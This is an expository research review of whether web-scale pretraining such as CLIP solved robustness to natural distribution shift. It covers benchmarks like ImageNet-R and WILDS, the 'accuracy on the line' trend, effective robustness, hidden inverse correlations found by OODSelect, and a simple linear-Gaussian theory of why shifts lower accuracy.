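# Whether pretraining scale solved robustness to natural distribution shift

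## What was asked in 2021, and the terms needed to answer it

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data it processes in use. It is common because training data come from particular places, years and instruments, and the model usually has to work in others. For example, ecologists may train a species classifier on photographs from one set of motion-triggered cameras, then use it on photographs from new cameras with different light, backgrounds and animals. A tumor detector trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may be used at another hospital that stains its slides differently. Accuracy often drops substantially in such cases, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found in *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets from similar applications.

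Early in 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) described CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP lost far less accuracy than earlier models on several tests of distribution shift, which suggested a possible remedy. In September of that year, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) still listed robustness to unusual events as an open problem. It cited the CLIP paper, but in a passage about capabilities that users discover after a model's release. The question since then has been whether training on very large and varied data solves the problem or only shifts the failures to inputs that are rare in the training data.

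Robustness matters for safety because systems with real responsibilities may meet conditions their developers did not foresee. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. They also tie robustness to alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. Even a system with well-chosen objectives could misgeneralize under a strange enough event and pursue the wrong goal. It might not look broken, because it could still carry out tasks competently. Their example of such a "competent error" is a digital assistant that can book a flight with a credit card but books one to the wrong city.

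### The 2021 problem statement

The relevant part of the list concerns "black swans" and tail risks. A black swan is a rare, high-impact event unlike anything before it. The long tail consists of the many situations that are each rare but together common. The two categories overlap but are not the same. The stock market crash of 1987, for example, was a long-tail event that, according to the paper, a prescient few saw as a possibility but that surprised almost everyone else.

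They asked for systems that can endure unusual and even once-in-a-century events, well beyond scoring better on existing tests. They wanted researchers to build benchmarks around "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, rather than "mild" ones, and to include cases that are hard even for people. Since nobody can anticipate everything during training, models should also adapt to a changing world and improve from novel experience. They argued that matching people would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed that groups of humans cope badly with rare, high-impact events. Future AI systems may also operate in larger and more tightly connected environments that produce more extreme events.

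Their worked example is the stop sign, which can be harder to recognize than it seems because it may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. Sometimes the right response is to ignore it, as when a traffic officer holds it upside down or when it appears on an open gate, a shirt, the side of a bus or the raised arm of a toll booth. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a summary of the paper, adds photographs of other such cases, including an ambulance in front of a green light, the reflection of a pedestrian and a group of people in costume.

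From examples like these, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" concludes that "Leveraging existing massive datasets is not enough to ensure robustness." Later evidence can test this claim, but it is narrower than it sounds. It describes the situation in 2021, and its support comes from one domain, driving, where models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed on long-tail road scenes. The source cited is Tesla's 2021 AI Day presentation. The paper's forecast is more cautious, that long-tail robustness "may become even more challenging". The paper also accepts that data can help. It observes that data and parameter count largely determine how well many systems perform, and it recommends creating "highly unusual but helpful data sources" because more experience of strange situations makes a system more robust. It rates the problem's tractability at the middle of three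 grades, which means that steady progress was expected. The paper's claim would be refuted by a finding that the ordinary contents of the web are enough for robustness, but not by a finding that more data helps.

### Kinds of shift

Koh and colleagues formalize distribution shift by treating the data as a mixture of domains, where a domain might be one camera, one hospital, or one region in one year. Each domain *d* has its own distribution *P*<sub>d</sub> over inputs and labels, and the training and test data weight these distributions differently. If the test domains had zero weight in training, as when a model is tested on data from a new hospital, the task is domain generalization. If the domains are the same and only their proportions differ, it is subpopulation shift, and the worry is poor accuracy on a group that was scarce in training. The boundary between the two is not sharp, since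 a test domain may be present in the training data at a very low frequency. This matters for pretraining scale because a large enough web collection may include a few examples of a domain that would otherwise be absent.

A natural distribution shift arises in real data when the place, time, camera, style or source changes. Researchers create a synthetic shift by altering test inputs, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over poorly, or not at all, to natural ones. The rest of this report is about natural shifts.

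In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as some reference training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. Both terms are relative to that reference. A pencil sketch of a lighthouse is OOD for a model trained only on photographs, but a model trained on 400 million assorted web images may have seen similar sketches in training. Researchers still call the sketch OOD in both cases because they use ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs, as the reference.

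A shift can reduce a classifier's accuracy even when the object in the picture is the same, partly because of spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but fail under a shift. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of tortoises and sea turtles. People photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can score well by looking at the background, but this approach fails on a tortoise in the water.

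### Pretraining, and how CLIP works

Pretraining means training a model on a large, broad dataset before anyone uses it for a particular task or adapts it to one. Fine-tuning means training that model further on data for one task. Zero-shot use means applying the pretrained model to a task without training it on that task's examples. A foundation model is a model pretrained on broad data and meant for many tasks.

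CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on batches of *N* images with their *N* captions, where *N* was 32,768. For each batch, the training program computes the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two lists of numbers point the same way) between every image and every caption. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lower that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. To classify a picture, the user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and runs the sentences through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder. A softmax function converts the similarities between the picture and the sentences into probabilities, and the most probable class is the prediction. The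 template helps because captions are rarely single words and because bare names are ambiguous; ImageNet, for example, has separate classes for the construction crane and the bird. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, as many as the original ResNet-50, a standard image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

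In computer vision, "zero-shot" had usually meant recognizing categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets absent from training, which is a weaker condition. They collected CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, and the queries included every entry in WordNet, the lexical database whose structure ImageNet follows. CLIP had therefore probably seen many pictures of ImageNet's categories. Radford and colleagues also warn that a zero-shot model can still exploit a spurious correlation if the web images and the test images share it.

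### The test sets

Much of the evidence about images uses ImageNet as its reference. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the competition that made it a standard. The usual version has over a million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories. The choice of categories is lopsided, with 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Five other test sets keep some or all of these categories and change the pictures.

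- ImageNet-V2 is a set of about 10,000 new photographs, which the researchers behind *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gathered by following the original collection process as closely as they could.
- ImageNet-R, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, exactly the kind of picture that ImageNet's own annotators had instructions to leave out.
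- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang and colleagues made, consists of sketch-like images and matches the ImageNet validation set in categories and size.
- ObjectNet contains household objects in entirely new photographs, which crowd workers supplied under controls on background, rotation and viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021); 113 of its categories, with 18,574 images, overlap with ImageNet's, by the count in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022).
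- ImageNet-A, from Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, holds 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 models got wrong.

To build ImageNet-A, its makers downloaded 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, discarded those that their ResNet-50 models classified correctly or came close to classifying correctly, and ended with 80. People recognize about 90% of the images in ImageNet-A, so the pictures are fair. But the selection builds in low accuracy for ResNet-50 and closely related models, so their low scores are weak evidence of how often such pictures turn up.

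Three more datasets come from the WILDS collection of Koh and colleagues and are closer to practical applications. iWildCam contains 203,029 camera-trap photographs of 182 animal species. Its test photographs come from cameras not used in training, and rare species count as much as common ones in the score. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later, and a model's score is its accuracy in the region where it does worst. Camelyon17 contains small patches of lymph-node slides from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumor in patches from a hospital not used in training.

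Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if its shift substantially lowered accuracy. They examined and left out others where it did not, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different locations. Because of this selection, WILDS can be used to test whether pretraining repairs known failures, but not to estimate what share of real shifts cause them.

### Three meanings of "solved"

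People who disagree about whether scale solved the problem often mean different things by "solved". On the weakest reading, the problem is solved when the accuracy gap closes on known benchmarks, so that a model does as well on ImageNet-R or Camelyon17's new hospital as on the matching ID test. This is a reasonable target. Taori and colleagues argue that an ideal robust classifier should have no substantial gap on test sets whose labels people have checked, and they cite an experiment in which humans scored about equally on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The weakest reading is also the easiest to satisfy by accident, because the benchmarks are fixed and public while training collections keep growing.

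A stricter reading requires the gap to close for shifts that are absent from the training data. Before CLIP, Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help on ImageNet-R, but they declined to count this as evidence for pretraining in general, because Instagram is full of renditions and ImageNet excludes them. Whether a model generalizes or has already seen similar data would hardly matter if the web covered nearly everything, but the web does not yet cover images from a hospital's new scanner or next year's events. Koh and colleagues note that no model can generalize to arbitrary shifts, so even the stricter reading has to be limited to shifts for which the training data contains something a model could learn from.

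The strictest reading, and the closest to the 2021 list, is that failures in the tail become rare enough for high-stakes use. Hendrycks and colleagues set no threshold and ask only that systems be "unusually" robust, and the tolerable failure rate surely differs between a photo album and a car. Average accuracy on a benchmark gives almost no information about failures this rare, because on 7,500 test images, a model that fails once in a hundred thousand cases and one that fails once in a million will both most likely make no mistakes.

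Some writers hold that scale cannot meet this standard even in principle. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable to black swans at any capacity or scale, because such events can come from misjudging how likely or how harmful something is, even in a world that does not change. *Position* (2025) makes a related argument mathematically. It derives a gap between the value of an agent's policy in the real environment and its value in the agent's own model of that environment. The gap stays above zero as long as the model treats certain disastrous states as impossible, and more fine-tuning on already-known data does not remove it. But the same reasoning implies that the gap shrinks as the model approaches the real environment, and only measurements can show whether broad pretraining brings it close enough.

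## Comparing many models: accuracy on new data follows accuracy on familiar data

The size of a model's accuracy loss on new data is hard to interpret without other models for comparison. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on a shifted version of it may be unusually fragile, or every network with similar ImageNet accuracy may lose about ten percentage points. Theory offered little help before 2021, because its standard results bound the difference between a model's two accuracies by a measure of the distance between the two data distributions. When the distributions are far apart, these bounds allow almost any accuracy on the new data.

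Across many kinds of model and many shifts, OOD accuracy is a nearly linear function of ID accuracy once both are rescaled. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) documented this pattern most widely, and researchers now call it by the paper's title.

### How the comparison works

Miller and colleagues trained a large set of models on data from one distribution, varying the type of model, the settings, the random seed and the amount of data. They tested each model on held-out data from the same distribution (ID) and on data from a shifted one (OOD), then plotted its OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from older methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests to the neural networks of the time, and about 100,000 test runs.

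The axes of these plots use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%. This scale suits accuracy because the last few points are the hardest to gain, and because accuracy cannot exceed 100% and so cannot follow a straight line for long on an ordinary scale.

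On these axes, many of the plots are nearly straight lines. Fit is usually measured by *R*², the share of the variation in (rescaled) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. It was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.984 for 162 models on FMoW, the satellite images from later years. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it was at least 0.991 on four other collections of similar pictures. iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, needed two lines. Models that Miller and colleagues had pretrained on ImageNet followed one with an *R*² of 0.881, while models trained from scratch followed the other only loosely, with an *R*² of 0.536.

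The lines do not fall on the diagonal, where a model would do equally well on both tests, so the loss in accuracy is predictable but can still be large. A simple mathematical model with normally distributed data may help explain the lines, because it produces them when the direction of the shift is unrelated to anything the classifiers have learned.

The most useful experiments on scale are those in which Miller and colleagues changed one thing at a time. They trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1% to 80% of the training set. Models trained on less data did worse on both tests but stayed on the same line as models trained on the full set (*R*² of 0.99). More data from the same source therefore moves a model up the line, without raising its accuracy on new data above what the line predicts. Longer training and larger networks had the same effect.

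### Where one line does not fit

On Camelyon17, the tumor-detection task, the models' ID and OOD accuracies do not fall on a line. Among models with about 95% ID accuracy, accuracy on slides from the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so ID accuracy was almost no help in choosing between them. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor pretraining on ImageNet removed the spread, but strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced it. Miller and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is the similarity of patches from the same slide or hospital, which makes the test set effectively smaller than it looks. When they imitated this similarity with near-duplicate CIFAR-10 images, OOD accuracy became more erratic.

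Pretraining sometimes changes the line and sometimes does not. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on FMoW did better on both the ID and OOD tests than networks trained only on FMoW, but fell on the same line. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks fell on a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's photographs have more varied viewpoints than camera-trap photographs, so a network can learn from them to disregard viewpoint. This would help little on FMoW, because satellites always look straight down. Miller and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the idea that pretraining helps when the pretraining data contain the kind of variation that the shift introduces.

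They also tested ImageNet networks, which can classify CIFAR-10 pictures without training on CIFAR-10 because ImageNet includes the ten classes. These networks' training gives them no advantage on either the original CIFAR-10 test set or its later re-collection. The networks' line was closer to the diagonal than that of ordinary CIFAR-10 models, but still below it. So part of the usual accuracy drop comes from fitting the training source too closely, and part comes from the new pictures being harder for current models, although people do about equally well on both sets.

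### Effective robustness

A line through many ordinary models gives a baseline for judging a new one. Taori and colleagues had turned this into a measure the year before. They illustrate the need for it with two models, one that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops only 5. The second model's higher OOD score may just reflect that it is a better classifier in general.

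To separate the two things, Taori and colleagues fit a function *β* that takes a model's ID accuracy and returns the OOD accuracy one would expect of an ordinary model. The effective robustness of a model *f* is then

*ρ*(*f*) = acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*f*) − *β*(acc<sub>ID</sub>(*f*)).

For ImageNet, they fitted *β* to 78 models trained on the standard ImageNet data with no special measures for robustness. They rescaled accuracies with the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has nearly the same effect as the probit and is easier to compute by hand.

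As an example with invented numbers, suppose the baseline in logits is a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.5. A model with 76% ID accuracy has a logit of ln(0.76/0.24), or about 1.15. The baseline predicts a logit of 1.15 − 0.5 = 0.65 on the shifted test, or about 66% accuracy. If the model scores 70% there, its effective robustness is about 4 points, though its accuracy is still 6 points lower than on the ID test.

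The same invented baseline shows how the accuracy gap can shrink without any effective robustness. It predicts that a model with 76% ID accuracy will lose 10 points under the shift, while a model with 90% will lose only 5.5, scoring about 84.5%. A model that is better at everything therefore comes closer to "solving" a benchmark in the weakest sense, which is closing the accuracy gap. Pretraining on more data could help in this way, by moving models up the line, or it could lift them above the line. Either would benefit users, but only rising above the line means that a model copes with the shift better than its ID accuracy predicts.

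Effective robustness can also mislead, because a change to a model might raise it while lowering accuracy on both the original and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of the changed model minus that of the original. They found that the two measures conflict for some networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny, deliberately misleading changes. On a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighboring video frames, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 networks with this training scored on average 8.5 points lower on the shifted test than the same networks without it.

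Among the 204 models in that study, only training on more varied data raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and the gains were small for accurate models. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points, and several pretrained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. One trained on 300 million images from Google's internal collection was 0.23 points below the baseline. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) later found that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution does not affect effective robustness on these shifts. The amount of data alone therefore cannot explain why CLIP was well above the ImageNet line.

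The measure is only as reliable as the baseline. On ImageNet-A, which contains only pictures that ResNet-50 models got wrong, the plot bends sharply. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit two lines. On Camelyon17, similar models score anywhere from 50% to 95%, so a baseline would be of very little use.

### Trade-offs that the choice of models can hide

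The trend across models also depends on which models researchers compare. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue that earlier studies compared too narrow a range of models and so missed cases where higher accuracy on familiar (ID) data goes with lower accuracy on new (OOD) data. Such cases are possible when the new data reverse a spurious correlation. For example, if familiar photographs mostly showed tortoises on land and sea turtles in water, and new photographs mostly showed the opposite, a model that relied more on the background would do better on the familiar photographs and worse on the new ones.

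Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data and with ten new seeds, to produce 1,000 models. Within nearly all of the ten groups, the models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. But the differences in ID accuracy were tiny, and some of the patterns are visible only in enlarged plots.

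To cover a wider range, Teney and colleagues then trained 24 copies of the last layer at once, with a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features. OOD accuracy now clearly rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, perhaps because the models had begun to learn details of the familiar hospitals that did not hold at the new one.

They could also make the pattern disappear by keeping only the models with ten passes of ordinary training and pooling all ten groups in one plot. The falling trends then turned into a vertical band, with similar ID accuracies and scattered OOD ones. A large earlier study by Florian Wenzel and colleagues had shown the same band when it reported no trade-offs. Researchers often keep only the version of each model that does best on ID data, which similarly discards the models that could have revealed a trade-off.

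Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to differing extents in four of five further datasets, but they do not estimate how common such patterns are in general. The trade-off on Camelyon17 can be avoided, since other researchers have beaten both the best ID and the best OOD accuracy of Teney and colleagues by building in knowledge about the task. The inverse patterns refute the rule that improving ID accuracy always helps, but they do not contradict the high correlations that Miller and colleagues found in some datasets.

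They also doubt that larger training sets alone would remove the problem. If most pictures of an object show it against one background, a bigger sample from the same source will have the same imbalance. It will include more of the rare combinations, but they expect rare situations to be about as hard for a model as ones missing from the training data. They offer no measurements to support this argument, and it applies to more data of the same kind, but web-scale pretraining usually changes the mix of data too.

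### Failures that an average can hide

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for problems in the test data rather than in the choice of models. An OOD test set may contain several kinds of example. If models with higher ID accuracy do much better on some kinds and slightly worse on others, average OOD accuracy will still rise with ID accuracy, hiding the decline. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches for the examples on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

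1. Train many varied models on the ID data, between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset, and measure the accuracy of each on held-out ID data.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record a 1 for a right answer and a 0 for a wrong one. The result is a table with a row for each model and a column for each example.
3. Fix a number *S*, and search for the *S* examples on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their ID accuracy.
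4. Recompute the correlation on those examples with models that played no part in the search.

The third step is the hard one, because nobody can check every possible subset of 70,000 images. Salaudeen and colleagues give each example *j* a weight *s*<sub>j</sub> between 0 and 1 and adjust all the weights gradually to minimize

corr(acc<sub>ID</sub>, acc<sub>OOD</sub>(*s*)) + *λ*(*S* − Σ*s*<sub>j</sub>)².

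The first term is the correlation across models, with accuracies on the probit scale. The second penalizes selections whose total weight differs from *S*. They repeat the search for many values of *S* and report the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

Their most striking result concerns chest X-rays. The models trained on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray shows anything abnormal, and the OOD test used a fifth, MIMIC-CXR, with 71,433 images from a single institution. Across all these images, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. (Their full list of results gives −0.46 for a subset of the same size.) On smaller subsets the correlation was almost perfectly negative, with −0.99 for 30,000 images.

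Correlations varied widely across the other datasets. The table shows the correlations from the full list of results. Its last column gives the correlation between the models' ranks, which a few extreme models cannot distort as easily.

| OOD test set | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
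| Online comments, toxic or not (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
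| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to classify sketches, the search found an inverse subset of only about 6% of the images. This result is doubtful because the correlation is less than two standard errors from zero and the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that such a small subset may be uninformative. The rank correlation is also positive for hospital 5 of Camelyon17, which weakens their statement that outliers do not drive the results. For the X-rays and the online comments, the correlation and rank correlation agree.

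A negative correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its steepness. If accuracy on 55,000 X-rays falls as ID accuracy rises, but accuracy over all 71,433 rises, then accuracy on the other 16,433 must rise steeply, and the fall on the larger group may be shallow. In a public account of the work, *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), the senior author, Marzyeh Ghassemi, says that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". But a correlation of −0.3 or −0.5 across hundreds of models does not mean that the best model on average is the worst on that data. The lower figure of 6% comes from PACS.

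### Whether the search could have found such subsets anywhere

One objection is that a search through tens of thousands of examples for the worst possible subset is bound to find something. Any two models disagree on some images, so an analyst could collect the ones that the weaker model happened to get right.

Testing on held-out models is the best answer to this. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to choose the examples, 20% to settle the details of the search, and the last 20% to compute the reported correlations. Lucky guesses by weak models in the first group would not recur in the last. A stricter version kept each family of networks on one side of the split, so that examples chosen using one family were tested on models of a different design. In their example, the X-ray data, the inverse correlation changed in strength but remained. Part of the effect therefore depends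 on the network's design, and part is common to networks trained on the same data.

Random subsets behaved like the full test sets. The correlation was 0.84 for 55,000 random X-rays. This shows, as most people would have expected, that taking a subset does not by itself reverse the trend. It does not address the objection about deliberate choice.

A more informative comparison is with the images that most models misclassified, which should give the same result if OODSelect merely gathered hard or mislabeled images. The correlation was −0.37 for the 10,000 hardest X-rays and −0.99 for the 10,000 that OODSelect selected. For the 55,000 hardest, it was 0.84. Difficulty therefore explains little of the X-ray result. It may explain more at hospital 5 of Camelyon17, where the 500 hardest patches had a correlation of −0.51 and a rank correlation of −0.63, while the 500 selected patches had a positive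 rank correlation.

So chance and difficulty do not explain the strongest cases. It is harder to establish whether spurious correlations do, as the paper's title states. Models with higher ID accuracy might instead call more X-rays abnormal, or fewer, and so do worse on one of the two classes. The share of normal X-rays was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the full set (38%), which counts against the simplest version of that idea. The subset also had more patients in one category of pleural disease, which affects the lining of the lungs (68% against 61%). The difference is real but not large, and it does not identify the feature that misled the models. Most of the other datasets lack such patient information, and an attempt to have AI models describe the selected pictures gave inconsistent results. In the conference proceedings abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive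 correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, which is suitably more careful than the "is often" in another version.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on chest X-rays has found the same overall trend, but looser. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) took 44 models trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and compared them on outside collections. They scored each model by how well it ranked patients with a condition above patients without it. On the probit scale, the correlation between ID and OOD scores was 0.79 to 0.83 on three collections, including MIMIC-CXR, and 0.45 on a fourth that tests only for pneumonia. Squaring the first three correlations, to compare them with the fits of Miller and colleagues, gives 0.62 to 0.69. The typical ImageNet plot is far tighter, and a hospital could not predict a model's performance from a trend this loose with much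 confidence.

Some of the scatter is predictable. Using only images from the familiar source, Mahbub and Biswas measured how much a model's output differs between two X-rays of the same patient, relative to the difference between X-rays of different patients. Models with steadier outputs for the same patient tended to do better on the new collections than their ID scores predicted, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. Mahbub and Biswas did not search the test collections for groups of patients on whom the trend reverses, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts OODSelect.

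Average accuracy over a whole test set also hides how well a model does on its worst group. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for cases where the mix of data sources changes between training and use, accuracy on the worst group in familiar data did not reliably predict accuracy on the worst group in new data. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only five training runs, but it is consistent with the Camelyon17 scatter.

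Even where a good line exists, drawing it requires labeled data from the new source. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods that try to predict OOD performance from unlabeled data, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most did well on synthetic shifts but generally failed on natural ones.

### Models with web-scale pretraining

The evidence from OODSelect comes mostly from models that are modest by current standards. The image models included ResNets and vision transformers, initialized either from ImageNet pretraining or from scratch, and the text models ranged from BERT (2018) to GPT-2 (2019). All of them were then trained on each task's ID data. The results show how networks can fail after ordinary fine-tuning, but not whether pretraining on hundreds of millions of varied images would prevent those failures.

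Salaudeen and colleagues ran one small test with zero-shot models that match images to text. On the subsets that had reversed the trend for the other networks, the correlation stayed positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models had no training on the task's ID data, so both sets of images were new to them and there was no familiar source to overfit. Or the models may have trained on both sets, since many of the datasets are public. A positive correlation can also occur when accuracy is poor throughout, because it means only that the models that did better on one set of images did better on the other.

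## What theory says pretraining can and cannot repair

The lines in these plots summarize how models have behaved so far. They do not show why a shift lowers accuracy as much as it does, or whether a larger pretraining set would lift a model above the line on a shift nobody has measured. To answer such questions, researchers have studied cases simple enough to solve exactly, mostly linear classifiers on artificial data. In these cases, the amount of pretraining data matters less than whether the data contain information about the shift and whether fine-tuning overrides that information.

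### A simple model that produces the line

Miller and colleagues start with two equally common classes, *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. Each input is a list of *d* numbers. Inputs of the first class scatter around a point *μ* and inputs of the second around −*μ*, following a bell curve with standard deviation *σ* in every direction. The shift replaces *μ* and *σ* with

*μ*′ = *αμ* + *β*Δ and *σ*′ = *γσ*.

Here *α* rescales the class mean and *γ* rescales the noise. An *α* below 1 brings the classes closer together. Δ is a random vector of length 1, and *β* sets how far the class mean moves along it.

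A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. If *θ* is the list of weights and ‖*θ*‖ its length, the classifier's ID accuracy on the probit scale is *θ*·*μ*/(‖*θ*‖*σ*). Putting *μ*′ and *σ*′ in place of *μ* and *σ* gives

probit(acc<sub>OOD</sub>) = (*α*/*γ*) probit(acc<sub>ID</sub>) + (*β*/*γσ*)(*θ*·Δ/‖*θ*‖).

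The first term is a straight line with slope *α*/*γ*. The second is the deviation from that line, which depends on how closely the weights align with Δ. If nothing in training carried information about Δ, the two directions are unrelated, and in high dimensions unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. By the theorem, the deviation is at most (*β*/*γσ*)√(2 ln(2/*p*)/*d*) with probability at least 1 − *p*, so increasing the number of dimensions *d* a hundredfold makes the bound ten times smaller.

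Miller and colleagues' simulation uses *α* = 0.7 and *γ* = 1. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. With their other settings (*d* = 100,000, *β* = 0.5 and *σ* of about 0.03), the theorem implies that the true OOD accuracy is between roughly 84.5% and 90% with 95% probability, and the typical deviation is only about one percentage point.

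More training data from the original source cannot change the slope, because that data contains no information about Δ. It only moves the classifier up the line, as it did with the real networks. In the simulation, nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests also followed the line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

### What the pretraining data would have to contain

Pretraining can lift a classifier above the line in this model only if the pretraining data carry information about Δ. The weights can then point partly in the direction of Δ, which makes the deviation positive. Data unrelated to Δ may still help the classifier estimate *μ*, but this raises ID and OOD accuracy together, along the line. Miller and colleagues simulated the first case by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution, whose class mean was shifted partly in the direction of Δ.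 OOD accuracy rose and ID accuracy fell. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line.

Results with CLIP give some support for applying this to real networks. When Miller and colleagues trained only a new last layer on top of CLIP, the resulting classifier was above the line on CIFAR-10, which has small everyday pictures, but not significantly above it on FMoW, which has satellite images. They suggest that the web images used to train CLIP show CIFAR-10's objects far more often than they show anything useful for satellite images. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it covers only two datasets. Experiments that remove chosen images from the pretraining data test the idea more directly.

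The weakest assumption is that Δ is random. Miller and colleagues also tested a shift pointing directly against the weights of one chosen classifier. It was 3% as long as the random shift, but at their settings it would reduce a classifier with 95% ID accuracy to about 75%, compared with 87.5% under the random shift. Natural shifts probably fall somewhere in between. A new hospital isn't chosen to fool a tumor detector, but if the detector relies on a particular stain and the hospital uses another, the shift runs against the detector's weights.

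### When the noise changes shape

The line also depends on the noise having the same shape before and after the shift. Suppose that ID noise is small in a few directions and large in the rest. A classifier can then do well on ID data by relying heavily on the low-noise directions, but a shift that adds equal noise in every direction damages those most. In one simulation, 490 of 500 directions had a variance of 0.5 and ten had a variance of 0.005, and the shift added 0.125 to each. The variance rose by a quarter in the high-noise directions and 26-fold in the low-noise ones. The line broke down, and the classifiers that did well after the shift were those trained with a heavier penalty on large weights. The line holds if a shift instead multiplies the noise by the same factor in every direction.

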